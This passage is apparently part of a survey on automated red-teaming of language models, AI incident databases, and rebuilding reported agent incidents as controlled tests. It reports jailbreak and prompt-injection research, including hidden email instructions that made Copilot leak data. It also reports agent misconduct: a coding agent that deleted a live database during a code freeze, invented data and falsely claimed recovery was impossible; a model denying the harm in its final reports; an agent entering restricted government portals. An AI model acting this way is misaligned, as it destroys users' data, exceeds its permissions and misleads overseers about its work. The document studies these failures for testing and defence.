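Red-teamers vary the probes, or inputs, they give to an unchanged AI system, whereas mutation testing changes the program and keeps the tests the same. The closest software method to red-teaming is therefore fuzzing, in which a tool generates large numbers of inputs for a program and checks for crashes or wrong results. Fuzzing tools have reused old bugs for over a decade. LangFuzz, an early example, took code fragments from tests that had once exposed bugs and put them into new test programs.

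Many automated red-teaming tools also learn from past failures, but mostly ones they caused. This can make their probes more and more alike.

### Fuzzing with old bug reports

*Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes FuzzGPT, a tool that uses a language model to generate new test inputs based on old bugs. It tests PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks. Each input is a short Python program that calls a particular library function. An earlier LLM-based fuzzer, TitanFuzz, tended to generate ordinary programs like those in its model's training data. Such programs rarely reach code that everyday use hasn't already exercised. Programs that had triggered old bugs seemed more likely to contain unusual features, such as empty arrays.

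The team searched the PyTorch and TensorFlow GitHub pages for bug reports and proposed fixes, and extracted the code people had posted to reproduce each bug. This produced 1,750 programs for PyTorch and 633 for TensorFlow. An LLM labelled each program with the function at fault. In a sample of 100 programs, 76 of the labels were correct.

FuzzGPT's standard prompt contains six of these programs, chosen at random, each with the name of the faulty function and a short description of the bug. The prompt then names a new function. The model (OpenAI's Codex, now outdated) describes a bug the function might have and writes a program to trigger it. FuzzGPT makes ten such prompts per function, each with new random examples, and takes ten programs from each.

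A newly generated program has no known correct output, so FuzzGPT looks for crashes and inconsistent results. For example, a calculation should give almost the same result on a CPU as on a GPU.

FuzzGPT found 76 bugs, and the libraries' developers confirmed 49 of them as previously unknown. TitanFuzz could find only 11 of those 49, even with the same checks. Rerunning the old programs unchanged could find only two, so FuzzGPT did much more than rediscover old failures.

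On 50 PyTorch functions, prompts without examples did by far the worst, both in code coverage and in the number of programs that ran without errors. Coverage rose with more examples but fell again when there were too many, perhaps because the model then stuck too closely to them. In another version, the model had to complete an old program with its ending removed. This covered 13% more code than a written instruction alone, but fewer than half as many of the programs ran without errors. Asking ChatGPT for strange or unconventional programs, without showing it old bugs, changed coverage by at most 3% compared with asking for typical ones.

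Choosing the examples carefully made less difference. Deng and colleagues tried several versions of maximal marginal relevance, some favouring bugs in functions similar to the new one and others favouring variety, and random selection was competitive with all of them. This comparison is close to the control missing from SMART's evaluation, because the random examples came from the same corpus of real bugs. The evidence is weakened by the lack of reported figures, and by the fact that they compared the functions, not the code around them. But the result makes sense for this task, because an empty array is worth trying on almost any function that accepts arrays, so it may not matter much which function first failed on one.

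An example in the prompt showed a crash caused by an array with a dimension of size zero. The model passed a similar array to PixelShuffle, an image-processing function, and exposed one of the new bugs when PyTorch crashed while computing a gradient. Judging by its title, the old bug report was also about PixelShuffle, so the two bugs may be closely related.

### Sampling from earlier successes

FuzzGPT's examples came from bugs other people had reported. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had no such collection, so they used a model's own earlier output. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model. Another copy of Gopher wrote questions for the chatbot, and a classifier judged whether its replies were offensive. The team first generated 500,000 questions without examples, and 3.7% led to an offensive reply.

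For the next batch, each prompt contained five of those questions as examples. The team drew them at random, but with a probability proportional to

$$e^{r/T},$$

where $r$ is the classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the reply was offensive. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours successful questions. With $T=0.1$, the team's main setting, a question that scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1. With $T=1$, it is only about twice as likely.

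The team also tried fine-tuning the model on successful questions and training it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each successful question. A penalty discourages the model from changing too much from its starting point. Self-BLEU, scored here from 0 to 100, is higher when the questions share more wording.

| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
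|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Five sampled examples | 7.7% | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| By people | 11.7% | 48.5 |

Sampling doubled the success rate with little loss of variety. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty was far more successful, but the model mostly repeated one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

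For a smaller question-writing model, self-BLEU does not seem to have captured one drawback of sampling. When the team lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.001, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 13.4% and self-BLEU barely changed (33.1 to 33.7), but the share of questions that were themselves offensive rose from 6.8% to 36.1%. Offensive questions are more likely to get offensive replies, so they probably account for part of the improvement. The wording may have stayed varied because there are many ways to word an insult. Developers would presumably worry more about a chatbot that insults polite users, and the higher success rate overstates how much more the new questions revealed about that problem.

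Examples drawn almost at random ($T=1$) hardly helped, raising the smaller model's success rate from 4.3% without examples to 5.4%. This doesn't conflict with the FuzzGPT result, because every program in FuzzGPT's collection had already triggered a bug, whereas most of the questions in this pool had failed to produce an offensive reply.

### A memory of what worked

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores attack methods as well as probes. An attack method is a procedure for rewriting a probe to make it more likely to succeed. One LLM-based agent searches recent research papers for methods, writes code for the promising ones and tests them. If a method succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it before adding it to the library.

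A second agent does the red-teaming. For each new probe, it uses embeddings to find similar earlier probes and the methods that worked on them. It also considers each method's overall success rate and cost, how well methods have worked together, and what it has already tried on the current probe. Its retrieval is much like SMART's, except that it looks for a method that worked instead of a bug to imitate.

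The team tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Its attack success rate was 0.82 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.69 for GPT-4o, 0.96 for Mixtral-8x7B and 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all models from 2024 or earlier. The best competing method scored higher on GPT-4o (0.76) but only 0.02 on Claude.

To see how much the agent's additions contributed, the team varied the library for the tests on Llama-3.1-70B:

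| Attack methods in the library | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human-made only | 0.75 |
| Proposed by the agent only | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.82 |

(The paper's text gives 0.86 for the full library, but both of its tables give 0.82.)

The agent's methods did about as well as the human-made ones, but the agent had taken several of them from published papers, so the result doesn't mean that it invented equally good attacks. It also added eight methods to an initial four, which gave it more to choose from. If each figure comes from all 240 requests, the difference between 0.75 and 0.78 is only about seven requests and could easily be chance. The comparison also can't show whether remembering past results helped, because it varies the contents of the library, not the use of the memory.

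To assess diversity, Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successful probes. AutoRedTeamer's probes covered about as wide an area as those in a human-written benchmark, and a wider area than those from PAIR, an older method that repeatedly rewrites a probe. But in this experiment AutoRedTeamer wrote its probes from a list of 314 risk categories, so much of the variety may have come from the list.

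### How selecting on success reduces diversity

Whether a store of past successes makes later probes more alike depends largely on whether new successes go back into it.

| | FuzzGPT | Perez and colleagues' sampling | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Programs that triggered reported bugs | Questions written without examples, with scores | Past probes, attack methods and their results |
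| How it selects | At random | At random, favouring successes | By similarity and past success |
| What its evaluation measures | Bugs found, code coverage | Offensive replies, self-BLEU | Attack success rate, number of queries |
| Do new successes go back in? | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a target model has two weaknesses. Probes of kind A succeed 20% of the time and probes of kind B succeed 10% of the time. A generator starts with equal numbers of each, stores only the successes, and copies them to produce the next round. If $p$ is the share of kind A in one round, its share in the next is

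$$p'=\frac{0.2\,p}{0.2\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}.$$

The share of A rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, and reaches 97% after five rounds. The overall success rate rises from 15% to almost 20%, so the generator seems to be improving, but it hardly ever tries kind B, which still works one time in ten. A developer who fixed the weakness behind A could easily believe that the model was now safe.

Real generators copy less exactly, and AutoRedTeamer is designed to try some methods it has used less. Both should slow the loop, but the success rate alone won't show whether they slow it enough.

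Reinforcement learning can create the same loop without a separate memory, because each reward makes the model more likely to repeat what has worked. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked this loop in an experiment with two open-weight models. An attacker model, Qwen2.5-14B, learned to write probes for a defender model, Phi-4-mini, while the defender learned to refuse the probes that had succeeded. The attacker's reward depended only on success. The experiment had three runs of twelve rounds, and each round updated the attacker twice and the defender once.

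After every attacker update, Tava had the attacker write eight probes for each of 26 harmful requests that it hadn't trained on. For each request $b$, let $d_b$ be the mean pairwise embedding distance between its valid probes. Tava's measure of attack diversity retention (ADR) is

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained attacker})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained attacker})}.$$

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original diversity, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. The table shows the final checks. Success is the share of requests for which the attacker's first probe worked against the original, untrained defender.

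| Run | ADR | ADR, similar lengths | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0% | 77% |

The attackers became far more successful during training but lost well over a third of their diversity. Part of that loss may reflect length, because the probes grew longer during training, and longer probes tended to have closer embeddings even before training began. Among probes of similar length, the loss is about 30%.

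In two of the runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell, so a tester who stopped early would have concluded that training made the probes more varied.

The attackers also changed their strategies. Tava sorted successful probes into seven families. One family made up none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 successes in the last three updates. At the final update, its share was 79% in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families were also common. The two runs still had the same ADR, so embedding distance evidently misses some important differences in strategy.

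The experiment doesn't establish what caused the loss, because it has no run with a fixed defender and none with a different reward. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that diversity was low in all three runs, which may exaggerate the effect.

The loss of diversity isn't always this large. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models, also without a reward for diversity. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, while its successful probes were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. More successful trained models also tended to produce more diverse probes.

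The 36,220 training prompts may explain this. Each could include a specific example of the goal and a suggested approach, both written by another LLM. The attacker often used these suggestions, so different prompts led to different probes. Similarly, SynthesizRR's output was varied because each of its prompts contained a different document. In earlier experiments with a single goal and a simple automatic detector as the judge, the probes were less complex and more often exploited flaws in the detector.

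### Rewarding difference from past attempts

Another option is to reward difference directly. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave an attacker model several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, its reward included the term

$$1-\max_{s}\,\mathrm{sim}(s,u),$$

where $u$ is the new probe and $s$ ranges over the earlier attempts. Maximal marginal relevance uses the same kind of penalty when choosing examples, but here it applies to what the model writes.

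The attacker's reward multiplies this term by a score for success. Suppose a probe has a success score of 0.9 but a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier attempt. It earns $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. A less reliable probe with a success score of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 earns $0.6\times0.7=0.42$. (The full reward also penalises length, because an attacker can make its probes look different by adding irrelevant text.)

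Probes for the same goal share a lot of content, which can hide differences in approach. One version of the method therefore removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, leaving mainly the style. These results are for attempts to get unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity columns use embedding distance, so higher values mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
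|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Varied goals, each with its own reward | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for difference | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus a reward for difference in style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Rewarding the attacker only for success nearly eliminated diversity. Giving it varied goals restored much of that diversity even before the team added a reward for difference, which fits the explanation for the NVIDIA result of Padmakumar and colleagues. The step that introduced varied goals also rewarded the attacker for staying close to the example it had for each goal, and further tests suggested that this reward contributed more than the goal-specific judging did.

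The success rates count any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged as unsafe, whether or not it met the attacker's goal. When the team checked for the goal itself, success was only 15% with varied goals and 3% with either reward for difference. The attacker had learned to trigger the classifier and largely ignored its goals.

The method worked better on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in material that the target model reads, as in the email attack on an AI assistant. A probe succeeded only if it achieved its particular goal. With the reward for difference in style, the attacker succeeded 35% of the time and had a diversity of 0.20. An untrained attacker had a similar diversity, 0.23, but succeeded 2% of the time.

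Rewarding attackers for difference can also make training unstable. When Padmakumar and colleagues added such a reward, some attackers became more diverse and more successful on new kinds of goal, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Keeping the best probes of each kind

Quality-diversity methods sort results into categories and keep the best ones in each, without relying on a general measure of difference. Rainbow Teaming used this approach to search for individual probes. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) later used it to train models that write probes. Its system, QDRT, has a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. One judge model identifies the risk in the target model's reply and scores how unsafe the reply is, and another identifies the probe's style.

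Each cell has its own limited store, and once the store is full, a new probe can enter only by outscoring the weakest probe in it. A kind of probe that succeeds often therefore can't push out kinds that belong to other cells. QDRT divides the styles among four attacker models and tells each attacker which cell to aim for. The reward is high only if the probe succeeds and has the requested risk and style.

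The evaluation keeps the highest-scoring probe in each cell and reports two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cells with a probe}}{154},\qquad \text{QD-score}=\sum_{\text{filled cells}}\text{best score in the cell}.$$

QDRT improved coverage by 27.63% and QD-score by 25.97% over earlier methods. Coverage is a weak measure because a cell counts as filled even if its best probe hardly works. The QD-score avoids this by adding up the scores. Still, both measures use the grid that QDRT trains on, and the earlier methods weren't designed to fill it. The result also depends on the judges, since an attacker could learn features that trigger the label for the requested style without changing its approach.

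The grid can also misrepresent how varied the probes are. Probes with the same risk and style share a cell even if they exploit quite different weaknesses, and probes in different cells may exploit the same weakness. QDRT takes its 14 risks from Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, and its styles from Rainbow Teaming, with one added. If a model fails in a way that fits none of the 14 risks, QDRT has no cell for that failure, so coverage could reach 100% without including it.

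## What AI incident databases contain

A failure with no cell in QDRT's grid may already have happened and been reported in the news. Several organisations collect such reports, and four of their collections could supply material for probes.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) groups public reports of the same event under one numbered incident. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and editors also search for them. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026).

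The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger and almost fully automatic collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 in mid-September, an increase of roughly 30 records a day. (A hazard could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.) The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service groups articles about the same event. Language models then classify the event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and write the record from three of the articles.

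The AI Incident Tracker at MIT uses an LLM to read the AIID's reports, rate the severity of ten kinds of harm and suggest possible causes. It adds no incidents of its own. Severity is hard to judge from these reports. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several LLMs agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had initially agreed with each other, but that could still mean weak agreement.

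*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records about AI agents, which act through tools such as a command line or an email account. This collection is the smallest and the closest to what a red-teamer needs.

| | One record is | Source | Size | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | an incident with its reports | submissions and editors' research | numbers up to 1618 (July 2026) | description, date, who built and used the system, who was harmed |
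| OECD monitor | an incident or hazard | news articles | about 19,533 (December 2026) | summary, country, industry, type and severity of harm |
| MIT tracker | an AIID incident with new labels | the AIID's reports | follows the AIID | type of risk, causes, severity of ten kinds of harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | an event, attack campaign or vulnerability | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories and court records | 487 (September 2026) | part of the system involved, trigger, autonomy, who acted, whether anyone was harmed |

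All four databases are far smaller than the corpus of 130,000 bugs that Wang and colleagues gave SMART, and many of their records are of little use for writing probes. On 1 December 2026, the OECD monitor's new entries included a forecast that AI could crash asset prices and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, neither of which involved a failure. Another entry combined two events, a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network and a real attack on the Canadian government. The attack also had its own entry.

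The AIID has a different problem, which is that many of its recent incidents are deliberate misuse of AI. Of the 148 incidents it added between May and July 2026, 76 are in Atherton's groups for scams, political influence, sexual images and misuse of people's identity. In most of these, somebody used AI to make a convincing fake and got what they wanted. Only 11 of the 148 are in the group that covers agents and cybersecurity.

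### One incident beside one bug fix

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody should change the running system, and that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. Here is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which covers the deletion, next to the bug-fix pair that SMART retrieved for the chart legend:

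| | Bug-fix pair | Incident 1152 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | the code containing `COLUMN_EDGE` | "Replit AI agent" |
| What led to it | the surrounding code shows where the mistake was made | "repeated instructions not to make changes", with no wording |
| What happened | anyone with the project can run the code and see | the agent reportedly deleted the database, invented data and wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible |
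| Correct version | the same code with `ROW_EDGE` | none |
| Who was harmed | not recorded | Lemkin, his company SaaStr and its users |
| Evidence | the code itself | five news reports |

The incident record is better on consequences, which a bug-fix pair leaves out entirely. But it lacks most of what someone would need to reproduce the failure:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that Replit gave the agent;
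- the earlier conversation, including what Lemkin wrote about the freeze and when;
- the tool outputs, meaning what the agent saw after each command it ran;
- the model version;
- a repaired version, meaning a changed agent that leaves the database alone in the same situation.

These gaps matter because different failures could fit the same incident record. The agent may have disregarded an instruction it had just received, in which case a probe needs one clear instruction. Lemkin may have given the instruction so much earlier that it had dropped out of the text the model could see, in which case the probe needs a very long conversation. Or a command may have returned an error that made deleting the database look like a repair, in which case the probe needs a misleading error message. An LLM that has only the incident record must guess which failure occurred, and it could easily write a convincing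 test for one that didn't happen.

More news reports don't necessarily fill in the missing information. Fortune's account relies on Lemkin's social media posts, and the AIID's five reports probably do too. One of the five headlines mistakenly calls the deleted database a codebase. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds labels for the industry and the type of harm but supplies none of the five missing items.

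Some records name the model. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor. The summary attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of "a routine task" but doesn't describe the task.

Records with little detail are also hard to search. For Incident 1152, the AIID's editors suggest a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted a user's files. The site's automatic text search instead returns incidents about an image classifier that labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. None of these would help anyone test a coding agent.

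Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, attribute much of the difficulty to records that describe the failure but hardly mention what the system was for. They describe a technique from the company Trustible in which an LLM writes a statement of purpose for each incident, as it might have read before the system went into use. A program then compares embeddings of these statements with embeddings of similar statements for a company's own systems. KITE similarly summarises a method before searching for bug mechanisms. Kornilova and colleagues give no figures for how often the matches are right, and they warn that finding no match doesn't show that a system is safe.

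### What incident analysts ask for

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to know and sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not imply that the agent has a mind like a person's.

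The three can all contribute to one incident, so investigators need evidence about each. Ezell and colleagues divide that evidence between the incident report and material that companies should keep for investigators:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | redacted logs or their non-sensitive parts | all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including any written reasoning |
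| The system | exact model and system version, public documentation, settings such as random seeds | change logs, details of training and evaluation |
| Tools | name, version and what each tool lets the agent do | attempted actions, returned data, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

For serious incidents, they also want investigators to have access to the same model version to rerun the events. This would supply four of the five items missing from the Replit record. The fifth, a repaired agent, would still be missing, although the change logs might show what the developer changed afterwards.

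Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories describe the attack but don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise that the instructions were untrusted, or recognised that they were and complied anyway. A tester would want to know, because labelling untrusted text more clearly might fix the first problem but not the second.

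Companies have reasons to withhold this material. McGregor (2026), who founded the AIID, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a detailed account of what went wrong would help a plaintiff's lawyer. Logs also contain private data, and some are deleted before anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of no storage. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the details may never reach a public database.

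### The Agent Incident Registry

The Registry aims to record how an agent failed as well as what harm followed. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, then merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Every record needs a source the team could retrieve and a quotation from it that supports the entry. Another 52 leads failed this test and don't count towards any figure.

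One curator assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the curator's choices, so the check caught errors but couldn't measure how often two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the Registry shows.

The Registry separates how an event became public from whether anyone suffered real harm:

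| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 179 of 202 cases in the first two groups, but in only 5 of 285 in the last two. This difference is expected, since researchers normally demonstrate flaws without hurting anyone, while accidents tend to become public because someone was harmed.

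Across the whole Registry, 38% of records involve real harm, but that figure mostly reflects the mix of sources. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 31% without any agent becoming safer.

The counts also cannot give a failure rate, because that requires the number of tasks the agents did. Suppose the Registry held ten deletions by each of two coding agents, one of which had done ten thousand tasks and the other ten million. The first would be a thousand times as likely to delete something on a given task, but the two counts would be the same. None of the four databases includes the number of tasks, and all of them miss failures that nobody reported.

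A few prolific sources can greatly change the figures. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the harmful or potentially harmful action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. A security research site, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336, none of which involved real harm. Excluding that site's records raises the share involving real harm to 31%, and excluding records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

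The AIID shows the same effect. Atherton noticed some faked election videos from Kosovo, then searched back through the local news for earlier cases. As a result, Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents in that summer's batch. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents occur. A generator that picked incidents at random would reproduce the clusters and write a disproportionate number of probes about Kosovan politics.

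Comparisons within the Registry can mislead too, because the mix of sources varies with the level of autonomy. Real harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but only 7 of the 83 assistant records are attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents, so these records can't show that autonomy is dangerous, though it may be.

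Even a registry designed for agents lacks details that its sources omit. All 487 records list the tools the agent could use as "unknown". In 390 of them, the sources don't establish whether any safeguard held or failed.

### Finding what a test set omits

Testers can also use a corpus of incidents to find gaps in an existing set of tests, which requires much less detail about each incident. They sort the incidents and the tests into the same categories, then look for categories that contain incidents but no tests.

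Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools. It combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In each case, the user makes an ordinary request and the tool's response contains a prompt injection.

The Registry divides agents into twelve attack surfaces, or parts through which something can go wrong, such as browser agents, stored memory and plug-ins. InjecAgent's cases cover three of them:

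| Attack surface | InjecAgent cases |
|---|---|
| Workplace assistants | 434 |
| Browser agents | 434 |
| Coding agents | 186 |
| The other nine | 0 |

The count of three involves some judgement. InjecAgent runs every case in the same generic test program, which strictly belongs to one surface, "agent framework". Kumar and colleagues instead considered what kind of product each tool would belong to in real use.

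Regardless of that choice, the more important gap is that every InjecAgent case has an attacker, while the Registry has 92 failures without one. These include the Replit deletion, cases where an agent published something without being asked, and robot or vehicle failures that involved no interference. Failures without an attacker make up 87 of the Registry's 184 cases of real harm and a majority of the separate collection behind *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which rebuilds reported incidents as tests.

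This is a serious gap for a company that tests its agents only with benchmarks like InjecAgent, though it would be unfair to call it a flaw in InjecAgent itself, which was designed to test hidden instructions. An agent could ignore all 62 attacks and still delete a database during a code freeze. To test for that, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the system's state and the recovery options, without including any attacker's text.

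The number of incidents in a category doesn't show how many tests the category needs, for the same reason that it doesn't give a failure rate. The method also can't reveal a gap in a test set if the corpus has the same gap. The Registry leaves out deepfakes, audits of biased output and most text-only jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions), so a test set that omitted all three could still appear complete.

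## Rebuilding reported incidents as controlled tests

To turn the Replit deletion into a probe, a tester has to decide on a likely cause and then check that it produces the failure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* describes ROGUE-AI, a system in which LLM agents do this work for many incidents. The agents treat each report as a claim about a cause and build an offline copy of the situation, called a replication. The models under test then work in two versions of the replication, an incident version containing the feature named in the report as the cause and a matched control lacking only that feature. Any extra harm in the incident version suggests that the feature contributed to it.

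### The Replit deletion as a claim

ROGUE-AI writes the claim in a report $R$ as five elements:

$$C(R)=\langle T,E,H,a^*,h\rangle.$$

| Element | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|
| $T$, the task | fix a broken search for executives in a demo application |
| $E$, the environment | a code repository under a code freeze |
| $H$, the hazard | a test suite that uses the production database |
| $a^*$, the action | running the tests |
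| $h$, the harm | loss of the production records |

The agent works in an isolated container with a real command line, under a code freeze stated in its system prompt. According to the project's README file, preview, testing and production share one database. The test suite starts by recreating the table of executives in that database, so an agent that repairs the search and runs `make test` to check its work deletes all 1,206 records. In the control, running the tests is still the obvious next step, but it leaves the records intact because the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

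After each session, a program checks whether the records are still there. It doesn't rely on the agent's own report, because such reports are often wrong. In 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

For a model $M$, the effect of the hazard is

$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(H)]-\Pr[h\mid \mathrm{do}(\neg H)].$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of waiting for it to occur. The report's claim is correct for that model if $\tau_M$ is above zero. The estimate of $\tau_M$ is the difference in harm rate (the share of sessions that end in harm) between incident and control sessions. One replication covers an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into Australian government health portals. Across five models, the restricted area was entered in 14 of 15 incident sessions and none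 of 30 control sessions, so the pooled estimate is $14/15-0/30$, or about 0.93.

In the Replit replication, the same five models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The models differed a lot. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped anything in its 6 original sessions or in 60 repeats, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably account for most of the deletions.

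### How close the replication is to the event

The choice of hazard is well supported. In its account of the deletion, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, called the shared database the biggest issue. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and announced that the company would separate the databases. According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to a development database, and the published app has its own production database. The matched control uses much the same arrangement.

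The action has less support. heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report that draws on Lemkin's screenshots, names a different command, `npm run db:push`, which the agent reportedly ran because the database looked empty. In many JavaScript projects, this command changes a database's structure to match the code. It is unrelated to running a test suite. The test suite may come from a later episode in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), in which Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database.

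The replication therefore tests whether a shared database is dangerous when an agent runs tests, which is slightly different from what the reports describe. It leaves out the empty-looking database that reportedly set off the deletion. A model that asks before running tests during a code freeze might still rush to repair a database that seems broken. (The agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence too, so nobody outside Replit can be sure what set it off.)

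Even Lemkin's instructions to the agent are uncertain. SaaStr links his eleven warnings in capital letters to the code freeze, but The Register quotes him about them right after describing a database of fictional people that the agent had created. heise names the model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4, but the ROGUE-AI team ran newer models.

### Conditions for a valid test

A replication has to meet five conditions:

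| Condition | What it requires | How ROGUE-AI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | Some behaviour causes the harm in the incident version | A scripted reckless agent and a model told to be reckless must both cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | Reckless runs in the control must end without harm |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and prompts |
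| Natural path | Ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, with no stronger inducement than in the report | A model from another vendor walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source | A card links each element to a sentence in the report |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is a fair estimate of the hazard's effect in that replication. The other two determine whether the replication tests the reported incident or a different one.

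Fidelity also strictly rules out added details. If a report omits something, such as the system prompt, the builder may fill the gap only with a neutral default and must mark it. The builder may not add a rule, prohibition, pressure or hint, because any of these could change the decision being tested. An invented deadline might push an agent into skipping a check, and a tool called `delete_prod_db` would reveal that the scenario is a test. An LLM given only a thin incident record and asked for a realistic test could easily add such details.

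The checks are useful but imperfect. When the team planted 80 forbidden sentences, the fidelity check caught 66. Four of the finished replications contained a sentence about scoring or a deadline that their reports lacked. Removing these sentences made little difference, as harm occurred in 27 of 59 incident sessions before the change and 27 of 57 after it. In another test, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

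The controls also have problems. Seven of the replications that reproduced the harm had no control that differed from the incident version only in the hazard, so part of the effect may have another cause. Reckless runs only sample what an agent might do. In the main experiment, controls produced harm in six replications, with most of it in two that involved shopping.

### From 253 reports to 108 replications

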